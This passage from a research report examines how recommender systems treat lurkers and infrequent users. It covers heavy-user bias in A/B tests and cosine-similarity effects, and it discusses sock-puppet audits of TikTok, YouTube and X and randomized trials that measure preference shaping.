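These gaps would matter less if nearly everybody rated something. Nonnecke and Preece wrote in 2000 that earlier reports put lurkers, members who don't post, at more than 90% of some online groups. Their own 12-week count of email discussion lists found a lower average of 55.5% per list, with a range from 0 to 99%. Pooled together, the lists had more than 60,000 members, of whom about 19,000 posted, so roughly two thirds were silent. The per-list average rises from about 55% to 81% if lurkers include people who posted up to three times in the 12 weeks.

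The 90% figure is still used in the "90-9-1 rule", a rule of thumb that 90% of people online only read, 9% contribute a little and 1% contribute most of the material. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) uses the rule to explain a gap in its data on news comments. The study measured how unequally people comment, but could include only those who had commented at least once, most of whom had written just one or two comments. Including the silent readers would make participation look even more unequal.

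The closest recent estimate comes from Ofcom, whose survey of 7,533 UK adults in late 2025 implies that about half of social media users do not actively post, share or comment. Ofcom also follows about 20 people through long interviews, and some had stopped posting. In the survey, the share of adults who worried that their posts might cause them problems later rose from 43% to 49% in a year.

US figures measure posting differently. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 Morning Consult survey, which found that 33% of social media users post at least daily. The other two thirds include weekly posters as well as lurkers. The Hill's *One-fourth of TikTok users responsible for nearly all content* reports Pew Research Center findings that about half of US adult TikTok users had never posted a video and 60% had never posted a public one. Pew also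 found that the quarter of users who posted most produced 98% of the public videos.

People who post may also be becoming less typical of the public. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) describes casual users disengaging while the most hostile partisans continue to post most often. A researcher who relies on visible activity would overestimate how polarised the services' users are.

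For a bookshop, a more useful number would be the share of customers who have bought books but never rated one. Amazon could work this out from its records but does not appear to have published it.

### Experiments also favour frequent users

Some evidence doesn't depend on ratings, such as the results of an A/B test, which is a randomised experiment on a live service. Lurkers can take part by visiting while the test is running, but people who visit often are more likely to be included.

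*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a website that has 200 users. Half are heavy users who visit every day, and half are light users who each have a 50% chance of visiting on a given day. A one-day test would include all 100 heavy users but only about 50 light users, so heavy users would make up two thirds of the sample instead of half.

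If a person visits with probability p each day, their chance of appearing in a test that lasts k days is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

More than 99% of the light users in the example would appear within a week, but a truly sporadic user, such as someone who opens the bookshop on two days a year, has about a 7% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

Wang and colleagues worked out how this affects the average daily effect of a new feature, where a day without a visit counts as zero. The test overstates that average because it leaves out people who never visited, for whom the effect was zero throughout. For a reasonably long test, the error is approximately

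true effect × f(0) ÷ k

Here f(0) is the density of people who hardly ever visit. Doubling the length of the test only halves the error. Wang and colleagues simulated a 14-day test on people whose daily chance of visiting was spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true effect was one third, and the test overstated it by about 7% on average.

They also offer a correction. Since the error shrinks in a known way as the test gets longer, a researcher can compare the result for k days with the result for k − 1 days and project what an endless test would show:

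corrected effect = k × (result for k days) − (k − 1) × (result for k − 1 days)

In the simulated case, their formulas give an expected result of 5/14 after 14 days and 14/39 after 13. The correction gives 14 × 5/14 − 13 × 14/39, or 5 − 4.667 = 0.333, which is the true value. In their simulations, the correction removed nearly all the error. When they added a novelty effect, so that people responded more strongly at first, it removed about two thirds.

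The correction extrapolates from people who visit to people who visit less, so, like reweighting, it misses anyone with no chance of visiting. Wang and colleagues also assume that users do not influence one another, which is why they exclude social media, and that the new feature does not change how often people visit. The assumption about visits is a problem for research on preference shaping, because a recommender that changes what people want may well change how often they come back.

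Later work found more ways that experiments can miss infrequent users. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) points out that a test inside an app may reach only people who have installed the latest version, who may be early adopters or unusually active. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns against averaging only over people who remain active. If 100 people click ten times each, and a new recommender drives 30 of them away while the rest click 12 times each, clicks per active user rise by 20% although total clicks fall by 16%.

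Even the number of people who stay can mislead at first. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes a simulated service with several types of user. A new algorithm increased the number of users for two periods because one type grew quickly, so the change would have looked successful in a short test. The total then declined and settled below its original level.

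The problem is still open in industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and lists "activity bias" among the unsolved challenges. It notes that a short test can miss people who are inactive while it runs. If those people respond differently, the test cannot establish the long-term effect without further assumptions. Companies with complete logs therefore have a milder form of the problem that Rystrøm had with public ratings.

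### What recommenders show people who give little feedback

A recommender must still show something to a person it knows little about, and the simplest choice is whatever is popular. One of the five algorithms Ihemelandu and Ekstrand tested does this, recommending the same popular items to everybody. They note that popular items are more likely to be seen and rated, and that recommenders then show them more often than their popularity justifies. The choices of people who act early or often can therefore become the default for those who arrive later.

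Default recommendations can have a political slant. Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* reviews studies from around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. Accounts that followed nobody, or engaged equally with content from different political sides, tended to receive more right-leaning or far-right material. The tendency was marked on X, visible on TikTok and weak on Instagram. These results show what the accounts were exposed to, but not whether such exposure shapes people's preferences. Only some of them describe what a lurker would see, because the accounts that engaged equally with each side were not silent.

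When a person visits often, the system can rely on implicit signals instead. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) uses activity files that TikTok users were paid to donate, which list every video they had seen but only some of the ones they had liked or shared. It treats the percentage of a video that a person watches as a sign of interest. But a lurker may finish a video out of irritation rather than approval, and leaves no one-star rating to show the difference. Purchases have a similar weakness. Adomavicius and colleagues cite the many one-star and two-star reviews from confirmed buyers as evidence that people often buy things they turn out not to like.

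Recommenders also use other people's feedback to fill gaps in a user's own. Nonnecke and Preece observed in 2000 that Amazon used customers' reviews to help both lurkers and posters decide what to buy. An item-to-item recommender goes further, using the customers that products have in common to work out which products are similar. A lurker who clicks on one thriller can then get recommendations based on what other readers rated.

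Suppose 1,000 people read a thriller and 20 of them rate it. Twelve of those 20 also rate a book about conspiracies, and four rate a gardening book. Nobody else rates either book. A common measure, cosine similarity, divides the number of people two books share by the square root of the product of their audiences:

- Conspiracy book: 12 ÷ √(20 × 12) = 0.77
- Gardening book: 4 ÷ √(20 × 4) = 0.45

The shop would recommend the conspiracy book first. But suppose that among the 980 silent readers of the thriller, 30 read the conspiracy book and 300 read the gardening book, and that both books have no other readers. Counting everyone who read the books, instead of only those who rated them, reverses the order:

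- Conspiracy book: 42 ÷ √(1,000 × 42) = 0.20
- Gardening book: 304 ÷ √(1,000 × 304) = 0.55

Twelve people have decided what the other readers see first. A shop that uses purchases would avoid this error, although people who buy more would still have more influence.

There is evidence that very active users have this kind of influence in politics. Researchers who analysed German users' political comments and likes found that hyperactive users, those far more active than average, became opinion leaders and affected which topics others discussed. They then trained recommendation algorithms on simulated political networks and found that people got different recommendations depending on whether hyperactive behaviour was taken into account. They could also manipulate the recommendations by placing hyperactive users at chosen points in the network. This shows that a vocal minority can change other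 people's recommendations but, because the networks were simulated, not how much it does so on a real service.

Activity on Facebook is concentrated enough to make the concern realistic. According to The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*, Matthew Hindman, Nathaniel Lubin and Trevor Davis found that the most active 3% of the 52 million users they observed accounted for 52% of likes, shares, reactions and comments. On average, people in that group were therefore about 35 times as active as the other users. Facebook gave posts points for such engagement and ranked people's feeds by those points, so a lurker's feed could depend heavily on the reactions of a small group. The researchers found that many people in this group spread misinformation or called for political violence.

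The recommender may also influence the ratings it collects. Adomavicius and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated an item higher after seeing an artificially high predicted rating and lower after seeing a low one. They call this effect "preference pollution". If a system then learns from those ratings, its earlier errors can affect what it recommends to people who have never rated anything.

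### How well these recommendations fit

Recommenders that learn from many people's feedback often perform well on average, but their quality can vary widely between individuals. It is hard to tell whether inactive people get worse recommendations, because the usual way of measuring quality also needs ratings. A typical test hides some of a person's ratings, has the recommender rank a list of items, and checks whether the hidden ones come near the top. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, for example, hid 20% of each test user's ratings. A lurker has no ratings to hide, so this test cannot measure the quality of their recommendations, just as Barrier-to-Exit is undefined for them. Most of Amazon's raters left only two or three ratings, and hiding a fifth of those would not work much better.

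The test can also make recommending popular items look more effective than it is. To save computing time, researchers often have the algorithm rank the hidden items against only a random sample of items the person has not rated. Most of the sampled items are obscure, while the hidden ones tend to be popular, so an algorithm can score well just by favouring popular items. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand found this effect in datasets where a few items had most of the ratings. On a MovieLens dataset of 25 million ratings, algorithms that favoured popular films kept high scores as the researchers added more random films, but their scores dropped sharply when they had to rank the whole catalogue.

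Using the whole catalogue causes a different error, because the test treats everything a person has not rated as something they do not want. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand created artificial users whose complete tastes they knew, and found that this kind of test underestimated the quality of every algorithm. A bestseller list might therefore suit lurkers better or worse than its test scores suggest. Lurkers who watch for hours may get recommendations that fit as well as anyone's. Sporadic users are more likely to get a poor fit because the system has less data about them, but these tests cannot show how poor.

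### Are quiet users shaped less or more?

If each recommendation changed a person's interests by the same small amount, a recommender would have little effect on people who seldom use it. Someone who saw 20 recommendations in a year would change a fiftieth as much as someone who saw 1,000. This argument applies to sporadic users, but not to a lurker who scrolls every evening and may see as many recommendations as any active rater.

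The opposite argument is that people with weaker habits are easier to influence. A reader who has finished 200 thrillers probably knows what they like, so one more recommendation may change little. Someone who reads two books a year may have no settled taste, and if they pick one of them from a bestseller list, the list has determined half of their reading that year. They are also more likely to see popular defaults than personalised recommendations. The argument is weaker for lurkers, who may have strong habits and closely personalised feeds.

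Which effect is larger depends on how influence builds up. If it accumulates steadily, the 50-fold difference in exposure will usually outweigh any difference in habits. If the first few recommendations have most of the effect, a sporadic user could change as much as a daily one. Small effects on people who rate little could also add up. In the Amazon data, people with 20 ratings or fewer outnumber active raters by about 42 to 1, so an effect one forty-second as large on each of them would produce about the same total change.

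No study appears to have measured how much recommendations change the preferences of lurkers or sporadic users compared with those of active raters. The German and Facebook findings concern influence over what people see. Survey data from Italy and the United States indicates that Facebook's 2018 decision to give engagement more weight contributed to ideological extremism and hostility between political camps, outcomes closer to a change in preferences. Researchers could use surveys, which can reach people who never post, to compare quiet and active users.

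Simulations often leave quiet people out by design. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* models a population in which everybody makes about five posts a day, but only the most active tenth of X users post more than that. To learn directly what happens to quiet people, researchers would have to select participants regardless of how active they are, randomly vary what the recommender shows them, and later ask all of them about their preferences, including those who had stopped visiting.

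## What can test accounts reveal about a recommender system?

A researcher who operates a test account chooses what to watch, skip or like, and can record everything the system shows the account. This kind of audit doesn't need customer ratings, so it isn't limited to active raters. It also records the recommendations themselves, which the Amazon study lacked. But a test account has no preferences of its own for the recommendations to change.

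### How an audit with test accounts works

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) classifies methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. One is the sock puppet audit, in which software operates the test accounts. Others rely on real users, for instance by recruiting people to collect data.

An audit of the bookshop's recommender could go like this:

1. Create several new accounts with the same age, country and type of device.
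2. Give them all an interest, for example by having each one search for thrillers and open 25 of them.
3. Change one behaviour in half of the accounts, so that they start skipping thrillers while the others keep opening them.
4. Record every book the shop recommends to each account.
5. Compare the share of thrillers in the two groups, and compare both with a baseline account that never showed an interest in them.

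The accounts differ only in the behaviour the researcher changed, so that behaviour explains any difference in recommendations too large to be chance. In the notation used earlier, the audit estimates P(A | do(O)), the system's responsiveness, which Barrier-to-Exit is designed to estimate from ratings alone.

Two accounts that behave identically can receive very different videos by chance. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) compared the hashtags on videos shown to two such accounts. It used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of hashtags two videos share divided by the total number of distinct hashtags on the two videos. Average similarity was 10% between the two feeds and around 20% between videos within one account's feed. An auditor who compared a single thriller account with a single cookery account could easily mistake this chance variation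 for an effect. Auditors therefore repeat each comparison, and they run the accounts at the same time because what is popular changes from day to day.

The baseline can mislead too. An account that skips every video is not neutral, because the system may treat skipping as a sign of dislike. A feed can also lean one way because the most popular videos do. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a Republican skew in TikTok's recommendations. To try to account for popularity, the audit compared what its accounts received with a prediction of what they would have received if recommendations had depended only on figures such as views, likes and comments.

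### How hard is it to leave an interest on TikTok?

Kaplan and colleagues tested this directly for cooking, fitness and sports betting. They trained accounts to show interest in a topic, had them try to leave it, and then had some of them return to it. Each phase lasted 200 videos, and the researchers ran the whole sequence five times per topic. ChatGPT classified each video as on or off topic from its description, hashtags and similar details. Its labels matched those of human raters about 95% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably somewhat low.

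In the training phase, each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You feed, TikTok's main page, watching every on-topic video to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of what the cooking account received, compared with 8.5% for a baseline account that skipped everything. The figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness.

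To compare ways of leaving, the researchers needed several accounts with exactly the same past. They cloned a trained account, because TikTok would have shown different videos to accounts trained separately. To make a clone, they recorded the messages the app had sent to TikTok about what the account watched and skipped, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. To check that this worked, they made four clones of a cooking account and retrieved the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each, without playing any. The clones received about as much cooking content as the original, and far more than three baseline accounts.

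Some clones then tried to leave by skipping every video. Others watched each on-topic video and tapped "Not Interested" afterwards. A separate test on cooking also kept some clones watching as before, with two accounts for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Tapped "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

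The feeds of the two accounts that tapped "Not Interested" were statistically indistinguishable from an unpersonalised feed. Together the accounts received 19 cooking videos, so each needed only about ten taps to leave a cooking-focused feed. Real users may have more trouble finding the button than tapping it ten times, since TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

People who never use buttons like "Not Interested" can only skip videos, and the accounts that skipped still received about half as much cooking content as those that kept watching. "Not Interested" reduced on-topic videos significantly more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen main runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five.

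In the last phase, some clones went back to watching the topic while others kept signaling disinterest. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the clone that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than the clone that kept signaling disinterest.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping stopped | Relapses after "Not Interested" stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
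| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Overall, accounts that skipped relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, and those that tapped "Not Interested" relapsed in 5 of 15. The differences between topics are less certain. Even if cooking and betting were equally prone to relapse, seven relapses in ten runs would split as unevenly as five to two by chance about one time in six.

Some betting videos may have come back even in the runs where the researchers found no relapse. If the account that kept tapping "Not Interested" received 10 betting videos out of 200, the returning account would have needed at least 25 to count as a relapse at the 99% confidence level they used.

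The returning accounts not only stopped signalling disinterest but also started watching the topic again, so a relapse shows that TikTok responds to renewed interest. Someone who has taken up cooking again would want that. But for someone trying to give up gambling, a single evening of watching betting videos might be enough to bring many more. Counting relapses can't show whether this responsiveness helps or harms the user.

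Kaplan and colleagues note that their accounts never took up a new interest while dropping the old one, as a real person probably would. The accounts also never liked, shared or commented on a video, or followed anyone. The researchers accept that their results are compatible with some TikTok users' reports that "Not Interested" does not work for them. A drop in videos on a topic can be statistically significant and still leave more of them than a person wants to see.

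### Leaving conspiracy videos on YouTube

An earlier audit on YouTube did give its accounts something new to watch. In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, had accounts watch 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. They ran ten accounts for each of five theories. Human annotators gave each recommended video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither. Averaged over the top ten recommendations, the scores for four of the theories were:

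| Theory | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

A "filter bubble" clearly formed for only two of the five theories. For the 9/11 accounts, videos promoting the conspiracy theory rose from 14% of recommendations to 43%, then fell back to 13%. The accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos also received significantly more misinformation, then less once they switched. For the other three theories, the first 40 videos caused no significant increase, and for the moon landing the score moved in the opposite direction.

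Watching debunking videos significantly improved the recommendations for every theory except the moon landing. But this test can overstate how easily users get away from conspiracy recommendations. An account that switches from flat-earth videos to videos refuting them gives YouTube plenty of evidence about what to recommend next, whereas someone who has lost interest gives much less. YouTube has also changed its recommender many times since 2021, so the figures describe an older system.

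### Averages can hide topics and groups of users

The YouTube results differed by topic, and a recent TikTok audit found much larger differences. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts set up to show interest in the flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics. A language model judged each video from its description and audio transcript. If the video matched the account's topic and stance, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Most accounts did the same with cooking videos, which served as a neutral topic.

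When the researchers trained accounts on both cooking and a polarising topic, cooking took over the feed and the polarising topic almost disappeared. In another group they trained accounts on the polarising topic only, although these accounts still watched any cooking videos they came across. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic received these totals:

- Climate change: 6 videos
- Vaccination: 126 videos
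- Flat earth: 735 videos
- US politics: 5,117 videos

Politics stayed at roughly 60% to 80% of the feed, while cooking videos displaced those on climate change and vaccination. The average across the four topics is about 1,500 videos, which is far from the figure for any one topic.

Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may suppress topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity alone cannot explain the gap, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times. But the rules the accounts followed may also have contributed to the gap. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, cooking made up 8.5% of a feed with no training, so an account that likes every cooking video soon gets many chances to show its interest. The eight climate accounts received only six climate videos between them in 15 days, so after their training they had almost no chance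 to show an interest in the climate. A small initial difference in what TikTok offers could therefore grow even if TikTok has no rule against climate videos.

Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting at the US election in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, each with a political outlook and details such as age and education, drawn from census and survey data. They used a language model to choose, in character, whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

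Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty had a profile that matched the persona, and three other sets of 20 each differed from it in one attribute that X could see or guess, which was location, age or gender. All 80 followed the same instructions, so the researchers could test whether X treated the same behaviour differently when it seemed to come from, for example, an older person. They measured how far X's recommended feed differed from its chronological one for six types of content, such as toxic or political posts.

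Averaged across all personas, the three signals had little effect. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Within personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at that level, roughly twice the 13 or so expected by chance. For each of the six types of content, joint tests also showed that the persona effects were not all zero. The effects were positive for some personas and negative for others, so they largely cancelled out in the average. If an older profile raises the share of toxic posts by two percentage points for one persona and lowers it by two for another, the average effect is zero even though the older profile changes what X shows both.

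Morosini and colleagues describe the results for individual personas as exploratory. About 13 of the 26 significant results are expected to be false positives, and there is no way to tell which. Their comparison by political outlook is firmer. Overall, toxic posts were 39% more common in the recommended feed than in the chronological one, where they made up 3.9% of posts. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, while right-leaning personas saw no clear change.

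A system-level audit can miss people, just as an average of user-level scores can, because researchers can only compare the groups they thought to include. An audit that only compares Democrats with Republicans, for example, would miss an effect on children who watch cartoons in Kyrgyz. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empire Amplifier* that most audits use categories that matter in the United States or Western Europe. Their own audit began with parents in Kyrgyzstan who worried that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. After watching a series of Kyrgyz cartoons, the test accounts were likely to receive fewer recommendations in Kyrgyz than brand-new accounts did.

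### Do the findings last?

Test accounts measure a system that keeps changing. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier TikTok audits, the older of which was more than three years old. The work took about nine months in total. The published code for one audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. Neither paper fully described how its accounts had behaved, and one had trained accounts on a sports event that was long over.

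TikTok had also changed. About one in four items was now an advertisement and one in twenty was a livestream, and the website's layout changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five of the accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. The researchers gave up on running accounts in Italy because TikTok banned them so quickly.

The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos mattered more. One reason may be that many of the test accounts' follows never registered. After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request the accounts' records from TikTok. The lists of watched videos were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, but those made in the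 mobile app appeared as expected.

Lost likes may affect other audits too. Pecher and colleagues used TikTok's website later in 2025 and relied on likes and bookmarks as a strong signal. If TikTok was still losing likes made on the website, their accounts may have signalled their interests mainly by watching videos. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the mobile app.

Conclusions can also depend on the measure of similarity. Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in the United States with accounts in other countries. By Jaccard similarity, the American feeds were around ten times as similar to one another as to most foreign ones. The researchers also used a looser measure, which counts two videos as fully similar if they share even one hashtag. By that measure, similarity was 80% to 90% among the American accounts and around 65% between most countries, so location appears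 to have a fairly modest effect instead of a decisive one.

Political findings seem especially short-lived. The audit of the 2024 election found that TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues used four accounts to watch left-leaning and right-leaning videos equally, and TikTok recommended mostly left-leaning ones. The two audits trained their accounts differently, so the contrast doesn't prove that TikTok changed its system. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events at the time may explain part of their result. Repeating an audit every few months with the same code could help distinguish changes in the news from changes in the recommender.

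### What a fixed rule leaves out

Even a perfectly repeatable audit would not detect preference shaping, because test accounts have no preferences to shape. Kaplan and colleagues' cooking accounts watched cooking videos because the researchers programmed them to. If TikTok had shown them only football for a year, they would still have watched every cooking video that appeared afterwards. The researcher sets the interest μ in the feedback loop, and the recommendations cannot change it.

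AI-driven accounts look more lifelike but have the same limit. The personas on X reacted to each post individually, but Morosini and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions fixed throughout the experiment. If a persona had drifted to the right, the researchers could not have told whether its feed changed because of its profile or its new opinions. Fixed instructions help an audit measure how the system responds, but they also prevent it from measuring how a person would respond to the feed.

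Test accounts can still provide evidence about preference shaping. An audit can show that a system keeps recommending betting videos to an account that skips them, which is one way a preference might persist. It can also show that a feed hardly changed, which makes it less plausible that the feed strongly affects people's tastes. In both cases, how people respond to the feed remains unknown.

Some researchers have made accounts more realistic by having them replay what real people watched. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used browsing records from a panel of Americans who had agreed to have their visits to websites tracked. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos that one panel member had watched, in the same order. One of them then continued with that person's next 60 videos. The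 other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the video at the top of the sidebar. The researchers scored how partisan each video was and calculated:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched

A positive result means that the person watched videos that were more partisan than those they would have seen by blindly following the recommendations. The researchers repeated this for 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did, and the gap was largest for the people who watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderated what people watched, at least after YouTube changed its system in 2019.

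Test accounts can also show how quickly YouTube stops recommending an interest. In one test, accounts replayed 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate channels. Far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage still showed a few after 90 moderate videos, and it adjusted more slowly after the longer history. How hard it is to leave an interest therefore depends partly on whether a person finds videos through the sidebar or the homepage.

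This study uses real viewing sequences, but the same basic limit applies. The formula treats whatever a person watched beyond the recommendations as their own preference. But that person had been using YouTube for months or years, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. Some of the videos they watched may also have come from recommendations. If YouTube had turned a moderate viewer into a far-right one before the records began, the replay would reproduce the far-right viewing and the formula would count it as the viewer's preference. The study provides good evidence of where YouTube's recommendations lead people with given tastes, but much weaker evidence of how they acquired those tastes.

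### Can test accounts stand in for lurkers and sporadic users?

Replaying histories works well for lurkers because the panel recorded what people watched even if they never liked or commented on anything. But it leaves out sporadic users, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues needed at least 140 videos per person over 15 months. Only 4,583 of the 48,026 panel members who used YouTube, about one in ten, had watched that many. That is a far larger share than the one in 300 book raters with a Barrier-to-Exit score. The panel also covered only desktop computers, so someone who watches every night on a phone could be missing.

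Other audits create new accounts and keep them inactive. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections that never posted, reposted or liked anything. They note that this is normal, since the least active three quarters of Twitter users post a median of zero times a month. Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's recommended feed shifted what these accounts saw slightly to the right, whatever their politics, but the choice of whom to follow had a larger effect.

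Like lurkers, these accounts didn't post. But each one followed up to a dozen new people a day, which few lurkers would do. They also lacked the signals that real lurkers provide when they stop at one post and scroll past another. Duskin and colleagues therefore describe their results as the recommender's starting assumptions, before it has any feedback on content. For a lurker who has used a service for years, the recommender already has plenty of that feedback.

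Kaplan and colleagues' skipping accounts may be a closer match for real lurkers. These accounts watched some videos to the end, skipped others and never liked or commented on anything. If real lurkers behave similarly, TikTok will detect a new interest within 200 videos, and they will find it harder to remove that interest from their feeds than people who use the "Not Interested" button.

When a user only watches videos, a recommender system may detect their interest in a subject such as pets more easily than their politics. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, first tried to give accounts a political leaning by having them watch many partisan videos. This did not personalise the feeds enough, so the researchers had the accounts search for partisan channels such as Fox News or MSNBC and watch videos there. Mosnar and colleagues found that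 watching had a strong effect for accounts interested in subjects such as food, pets and films.

Even with searching, only 17 of Yan and Wu's 20 trained accounts ended up with feeds that matched their assigned politics. The researchers dropped the other three, which made sense because they were testing whether TikTok orders comments differently for left-leaning and right-leaning users. In a study of how well TikTok recognises what quiet people want, those three failures would be part of the result. Leaving them out would repeat the flaw in Barrier-to-Exit, which gives no score to people who never manage to leave.

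New accounts can be poor stand-ins for sporadic users. A sporadic user may have opened their account years ago, and the service may have data on their contacts, their phone and what they watched last winter. Auditors remove such traces on purpose. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, reset each device's advertising identifier and refused TikTok access to its contacts. Some sporadic users may have no account at all. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 new accounts, notes that YouTube also makes recommendations to people without accounts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in tests that the match between recommendations and viewing history changed when an account was logged out.

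Test accounts can also skip videos much faster than some people would. The TikTok accounts skipped 200 videos in a row, and their feeds still held more cooking than the feeds of accounts that had tapped "Not Interested". A person who opens the app twice a year and sees 20 videos each time would need five years to skip as many. TikTok may also give less weight to old behaviour as time passes, so an account's apparent interest in cooking could fade without any skipping. An auditor could test this by cloning a trained account twice, running one clone straight away and the other after six idle months, and comparing each with a new account started on the same day as that clone's run.

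## Can experiments with real users show that preferences moved?

Unlike a test account, a person has preferences that recommendations could change. If researchers assign people at random to different recommenders and later find that the groups want different things, the recommender is the likely cause. In a trial on X, seven weeks of algorithmic recommendations changed some people's political opinions. Other trials have found smaller effects or none, and almost all of them have over-represented frequent users.

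### What random assignment provides

Suppose the bookshop tosses a coin for each of 10,000 customers to decide whether they keep the current recommender or get one that shows more cookbooks. Some people will take up cooking during the trial whatever the shop does, and a boom in cookbook publishing would reach everybody. Because the assignment is random, both influences should affect the two groups about equally. The customers who kept the old recommender therefore show roughly what would have happened to the others without the new one, the counterfactual that the Amazon ratings lacked.

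The shop has to compare everyone it assigned to each group, including customers who ignored the recommendations. Statisticians call the result an intention-to-treat effect. If the shop dropped customers who ignored the cookery page, it would compare keen cooks in one group with all kinds of readers in the other.

Clicks during the trial are a poor measure of what people want. If cookery fills half of one group's page and a tenth of the other's, the first group will click on more cookbooks even if nobody's taste has changed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how large this effect can be in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a site they built to resemble YouTube. People watched one political video and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations took the same side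 as the last video and two took the opposite side. In the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the opposite side.

Someone picking at random in the slanted version has a 75% chance of staying on the same side at the first choice, 25 points more than in the balanced version. The difference halves with each later choice, because the recommendations follow whichever side the person watched last:

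(25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125) ÷ 4 ≈ 12 points

One-sided viewing would therefore rise by 12 points even if no one's taste changed. The actual rise was about 12 points among conservatives and 6 among liberals.

Evidence of preference shaping has to come from outside the feed. Researchers can ask both groups the same survey questions about their opinions or interests. The bookshop could also end the trial by showing everyone the same 20 books in the same order and recording which ones they pick.

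### Treating people differently, then identically

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a way to measure lasting changes through behaviour. They developed it at Google to study how people respond to search advertising:

1. Before the test, both groups get the same version, which checks that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group gets version A and the other gets version B.
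3. In a "post-period", both groups get the same version again.

Since everyone now sees the same thing, a difference between the groups in the post-period reflects what people experienced during the test. For example, 5% of the bookshop's customers might click on a cookbook under recommender A and 12% under recommender B. Much of that gap could come from B showing more cookbooks. If the figures are 5% and 6% once both groups see the same page, the remaining percentage point is the lasting change.

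Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to detect gradual change by watching whether the gap widens during the test, because seasonal changes and updates to other parts of the system altered the immediate effect by more than the gradual change.

The post-period gives no results until the test is over, so Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, added a second experiment. Each day they gave version B to a new random set of people who otherwise received A. These people saw the same thing that day as those who had been on B for weeks, so any difference between the groups showed the effect of the earlier weeks on B. Across ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. They report that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove these shifts. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile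 search pages.

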